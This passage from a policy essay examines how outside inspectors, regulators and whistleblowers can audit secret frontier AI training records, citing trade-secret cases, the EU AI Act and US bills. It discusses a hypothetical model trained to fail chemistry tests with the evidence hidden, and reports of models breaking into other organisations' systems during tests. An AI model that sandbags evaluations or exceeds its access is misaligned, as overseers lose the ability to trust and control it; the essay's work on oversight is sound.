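4. The inspectors work on an isolated computer at the developer's office. Every evening, the referee takes a sealed copy of their notes and results, so an accident cannot destroy more than a day's work.
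5. The inspectors write their findings. The developer has seven days to object that a finding reveals a method, and the referee may reword it but may not change the answer.
6. The publishing team combines the findings with the results of the 500 questions and publishes its verdict. It can send further questions to the inspectors through the referee.

The inspectors could not read the whole record. If it had 100,000 entries and 100 of them taught the model to fail chemistry tests, a random sample of 3,000 entries would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100. If the four inspectors split the sample and spent two minutes on each entry, each would read for 25 hours. They could also search the whole record for the names of a few hundred chemicals.

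A suitable finding might be, "We read 3,000 random entries and every entry that mentioned a listed chemical, and none rewarded wrong answers." The inspectors would leave out the fact that the developer had saved its hardest examples for the end of training.

| | Inspectors | Publishing team |
|---|---|---|
| What they learn | How the developer trained the model | The answers to the agreed questions, and how the inspectors reached them |
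| What could leak through them | Any know-how they remember | Little beyond what the report contains |
| Whom they must trust | The developer, to provide the full record | The inspectors, to read it competently and honestly, and the referee |
| What they cannot test | Whether the developer left entries out | Whether the inspectors missed something |

When METR worked at Anthropic, the people who saw the secrets also helped to write about them. If different people did the two jobs, the writers could answer questions freely, because they would not know any training methods to reveal by accident. But they also could not check the evidence themselves to catch an inspector's mistake. To reduce this problem, two inspectors could judge some of the same entries independently, and the report could state how often they disagreed.

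### Who may look

Choosing the inspectors could cause as much trouble as choosing the questions. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, helped create Glaze and Nightshade, tools that artists use to make their pictures harmful or useless for training AI. Artists suing Stability AI and other companies wanted him to examine the companies' secret material. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Cisneros grants Stability AI’s motion to bar Sarah Andersen’s expert* (2025) reports that the judge refused, partly because Zhao would not stop developing such tools during the case and because his knowledge of image generators was not unique.

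The artists appealed to the district judge. Orrick (2025), in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, upheld the decision, even if it stretched the idea of a competitor to cover an academic. He added that Zhao could still testify and help the artists in other ways. Four years earlier, in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the company Northpointe's attempt to keep its material from Cynthia Rudin, an expert for the other side.

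Finding a substitute for Zhao was awkward. The judge had asked whether Emily Wenger, an assistant professor at Duke University, could take his place, according to *Magistrate Judge Cisneros asks parties in Andersen v. Stability* (2025), a post on the same blog. Wenger was Zhao's former student and had won recognition for her work on Glaze. Zhao was also serving as an expert in lawsuits against Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the blog's *Parties in Andersen v. Stability AI fight* (2025).

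AI auditing would often face this problem, because people who are good at finding weaknesses in models tend to publish attacks on them. A developer could use the reasoning in Zhao's case to exclude its best-informed critics. With two teams, a critic the developer excluded could still join the publishing team, write questions for the inspectors and challenge vague answers.

### Would a ban on later work be practical?

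Linn's first test suggests how to keep a ban narrow in the invented case. The ban should apply only to people who read the training record, not to those who merely tested the model. It should stop them from designing training methods for another developer, but not from taking other jobs there. It should last no longer than the developer's likely lead. If rivals would probably discover the same methods within eight months, most of a two-year ban would restrict the inspector without protecting the developer.

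Even a narrow ban would be a heavy burden on inspectors. A patent lawyer barred from drafting certain applications can still do other legal work, but many AI researchers design training methods for a living. The ban would also be hard to enforce if an inspector took a permitted job at a rival.

The model order's definition of an expert would make matters worse, because it excludes anyone who has ever worked for a competitor. Suppose 200 people can interpret a frontier training record, and 150 of them have worked for a frontier developer, which leaves 50 eligible. If five developers each had two audits a year, with four inspectors per audit, there would be 40 places to fill. If each audit took three months, that would require ten full-time inspectors, so a fifth of those eligible would have to choose auditing over jobs that probably pay much better. Those ten might then know the training methods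 of all five developers, which would make any of them a very valuable recruit.

Admitting people who left a developer at least two years earlier would enlarge the pool of inspectors, so each could work with only one or two developers. This is compatible with Brundage and colleagues' proposal for cooling-off periods in both directions, but not with permanently excluding former employees.

A contract that barred inspectors from joining a developer might also fail in court. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most agreements that stop people from taking a job. A long paid notice period would probably be easier to defend. The inspector would resign, stay on the auditor's payroll for eight months without seeing any new secrets, and then be free to work anywhere.

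At a salary of $900,000 a year, each notice period would cost $600,000. That is as much as Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate for a whole basic audit, but far less than the $500 million that the know-how might save a rival. A levy on all developers could pay for it, so that no inspector depended on the company under inspection. The levy would need to raise $600,000 a year if one of the ten inspectors left each year, or $3.6 million if auditors instead let 60 people read training records and the same share left.

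## Can the law require disclosure and still protect the secret?

The law can make a developer show its secrets to a regulator and punish officials who reveal them. American pesticide regulation already works this way. In the United States, the constitutional problem arises when the government publishes a secret that a company reasonably expected to stay confidential. The European Union gained the power to demand access to AI models in August 2026, but by early December it had not opened a formal case. American states have begun to require safety reports from AI developers, but let them redact trade secrets.

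### What a pesticide maker gets for its data

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell its pesticides. The EPA wanted to consult the data when rivals applied to sell similar products, and to release some of it to the public. Monsanto argued that both uses took its property.

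The court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether the EPA had taken it depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Would use or release be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about keeping safety data secret | No |
| From then to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not publish trade secrets or use them for rivals without consent | Yes, if the EPA broke the promise and Monsanto was not fully compensated |
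| After 30 September 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients; for most other data, payment from rivals for 15 years; public access to most safety data | No |

A company that knows the terms and submits its data to get a licence therefore has little ground to complain. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could claim money but could not stop the EPA from using the data.

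The 1978 law also protected some secrets more than others. The EPA could release safety data, but it could release manufacturing processes only when necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. It could not give data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without consent, and an official who leaked a secret committed a crime. An AI law could similarly protect a developer's training methods more than its test results.

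Requiring rivals to pay would be harder in AI. A pesticide company that relies on Monsanto's data has to apply to the EPA, so it is clear whom to bill, but an AI developer can use a rival's training method without being detected.

### When publication goes too far

In 1996, Massachusetts ordered tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". In the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), two of three judges held that this was an unconstitutional taking, though they disagreed about why. The lead opinion, by Judge Juan Torruella, weighed three factors:

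- **Expectations:** The companies had some reason to expect secrecy, because Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets and no other government published complete lists for each brand.
- **Economic impact:** Competitors had failed to copy the recipes by chemical analysis, and the lists would make this much easier. Some of the brands were worth billions of dollars.
- **Character of the government's action:** Publication would destroy the secrets completely, while the benefit to health was speculative.

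Massachusetts replied that nobody had to sell tobacco there. Torruella did not accept that this made the condition fair, because Monsanto had received a licence and a period of exclusive use, while Massachusetts offered only permission to sell a legal product.

He also pointed to two states whose rules the companies had obeyed without complaint. Texas collected full ingredient lists but kept trade secrets confidential. Minnesota made companies say publicly whether their products contained certain harmful substances, such as arsenic and lead. Together, these rules come close to a good design for an AI audit. In the invented case, a regulator could read the whole training record in confidence and tell the public only whether the model gives serious help with chemical weapons.

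An American law that published the training record itself would be much easier to challenge. But the ruling is not a firm guide to how such a case would end, because it binds courts only in a few north-eastern states and Puerto Rico, and Torruella might have decided differently if Massachusetts had shown that publication would improve health.

### Can the public request the file?

Once a government agency holds a developer's secrets, a journalist or a rival can request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential commercial information, but for decades many courts applied this exemption only if release would cause substantial competitive harm. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, tested that rule when it asked how much each grocery store received through food stamps.

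The Supreme Court dropped the harm requirement, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is essential, so a developer would be wise to get one in writing.

Wider protection makes it safer for a developer to cooperate, and the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that it may make some companies more willing to supply information. But it also makes bad news easier to hide. Justice Stephen Breyer, partly dissenting, wanted companies to show genuine harm to their business, so that they could not use the exemption merely to avoid embarrassment. Under the majority's rule, a promise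 of secrecy would be enough to protect the private results of a developer's own disappointing safety test.

The exemption covers information that the government obtains from someone else. If a government institute ran the 500 questions itself, it would have a weaker argument for withholding the score than for withholding the developer's documents. A law could avoid this dispute by requiring the institute to publish its verdict.

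### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, first request documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

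The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk. A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In return, the act requires officials and the experts they appoint to protect trade secrets. They may request only the information they strictly need, and they must secure it against hackers and delete it when they no longer need it, although they might still remember it.

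A developer also cannot avoid a bad result by never running a test, because the AI Office has the power to run it instead.

A separate Code of Practice deals with evaluators whom developers choose. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the act, or they can comply in another way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The code asks for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that this may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and their three access levels are an attempt to define the word. A developer and an evaluator could therefore disagree about access to internal signals and each cite the code in support.

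### What the EU has enforced by December 2026

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the models that pose the greatest risks. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests.

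The EU AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office did so after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

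*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December, but *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decision might be delayed until January. The requests so far show that the AI Office can make companies answer questions, but not yet how it would handle a secret model.

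Lawyers also disagree about whether the act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. The developer in the invented audit has not released its model, so if the exclusion applies, the AI Office might have to wait until customers could already use it. However, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

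The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If all 36 staff did nothing else for 46 weeks a year, they could complete about 60 assessments of that size, or two for each of 30 companies. But they must also read replies and prepare legal cases, so they will probably need outside experts.

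### American laws, bills and agreements

No American law described here gives an outside auditor a right to examine a frontier model. The main measures differ a great deal in what they ask of developers:

| Measure | What it requires or would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents to the state | In effect from 1 January 2026 |
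| New York's RAISE Act | Similar publication and incident reports | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | A permanent AI Safety Board, and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day | Introduced in the Senate on 24 September 2026 |
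| Agreements with the federal testing institute | Developers let the institute test models by consent | Voluntary; first signed by OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 |

SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but not to use any. Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. This description resembles the redaction statements that METR negotiates by contract, except that the developer writes it and no independent reader has to confirm that the missing passages did not affect the conclusion. The RAISE Act also allows redactions.

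The Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go much further by creating a federal testing programme. It would let the Department of Energy request a model's code, training data and weights, and would fine developers that released a model without taking part. That would solve the problem of access but could put several companies' weights in one government system, where a single break-in might expose them all. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends.

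For now, government testing in the United States depends mainly on consent. Hurel and colleagues describe how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing institute, made agreements with developers and tested models before release. In 2025, the government refocused it on national security, including possible hidden backdoors in foreign models. A company could therefore lose a willing tester, or the public could lose a source of evidence, without any change in the law.

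### Does compulsion work better than consent?

Voluntary testing has so far produced more tests than compulsory testing. Hurel and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, while the EU's compulsory system had yet to produce a published evaluation. But willing developers are easier to test, and compulsion matters most when a developer expects to fail and would otherwise refuse.

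| | Voluntary access | Compulsory access |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor learns | What the developer agrees to show | What the law lets the regulator demand, if it knows what to ask for |
| What leaks | Whatever the auditor sees and remembers | The same, and perhaps more if a regulator stores secrets from many companies |
| Whom each side must trust | The auditor trusts the developer's account; the developer trusts an auditor it chose | The regulator trusts the developer's answers, under threat of a fine; the developer trusts officials it did not choose |
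| What stays untestable | Anything the developer refuses to show | Anything the developer hides or the regulator fails to think of |

A large fine can make refusal irrational. Suppose the developer in the invented case has an annual turnover of €20 billion and thinks there is a 1% chance that inspection will leak know-how it values at €500 million. Its expected loss from complying is €5 million, while refusing could bring a fine of up to €600 million. The developer could still withdraw from the European market, but few companies would give up that many customers to protect a secret that inspection probably wouldn't leak.

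A fine is less useful for getting good explanations. When METR questioned Anthropic's account of its training, the company investigated and corrected its own report. A developer facing a penalty might have its lawyers write a narrow, accurate answer to the same question. A regulator also has to know that there is something to ask about. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the European lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post.

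An auditor chosen by agreement could do the detailed work, and a regulator could step in only if the developer refused access or redacted information that the verdict depended on. The regulator would then see fewer secrets, and the developer would have more reason to cooperate with the auditor.

### Employees who know what is missing

Insiders can reveal omissions that no auditor could detect from the files. Suppose the developer in the invented case hands over its training record after deleting the entries that taught its model to fail chemistry tests. Hashes and secure enclaves would not expose the deletion, but the staff who ran the training would know. If 20 people knew and each had an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 88%. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 33%.

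The law's protection for an employee who reports the omission can depend on whom she tells. Since 2016, American trade secret law has given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Telling a private auditor would not qualify, even if the auditor had signed a confidentiality agreement. It is also unclear whether the immunity would apply if the developer had done something dangerous but legal.

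SB 53 closes part of that gap. It forbids large frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company. The protection covers only employees responsible for managing the most serious risks, so an engineer who prepared the training data might not qualify. A federal bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people, including contractors.

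The EU's whistleblower rules cover contractors as well as employees. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool, as well as separate tools for complaints and for businesses that build on general-purpose models. Reports through these channels could help a small evaluation unit decide where to look, so it wouldn't need to demand full disclosure from every developer.

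### Testers who come uninvited

Researchers who test a released model without the developer's permission need no secret documents, but they can break the terms of their customer accounts by trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. This policy does not stop a developer from closing an account or suing, and a test for chemical-weapons knowledge may not count as security research.

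The EU's code offers more to evaluators whom a developer has given access. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting weaknesses, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The companies also promise not to train on the test questions without permission, which would protect the auditor's 500 questions from deliberate reuse.

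A fixed delay suits this kind of finding well because the developer gets time to repair a safeguard but cannot suppress the result. The code allows a longer delay only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would make the danger materially worse. But it contains no clear commitment to uninvited researchers with ordinary accounts, although they are the most likely to report something the developer did not want tested.
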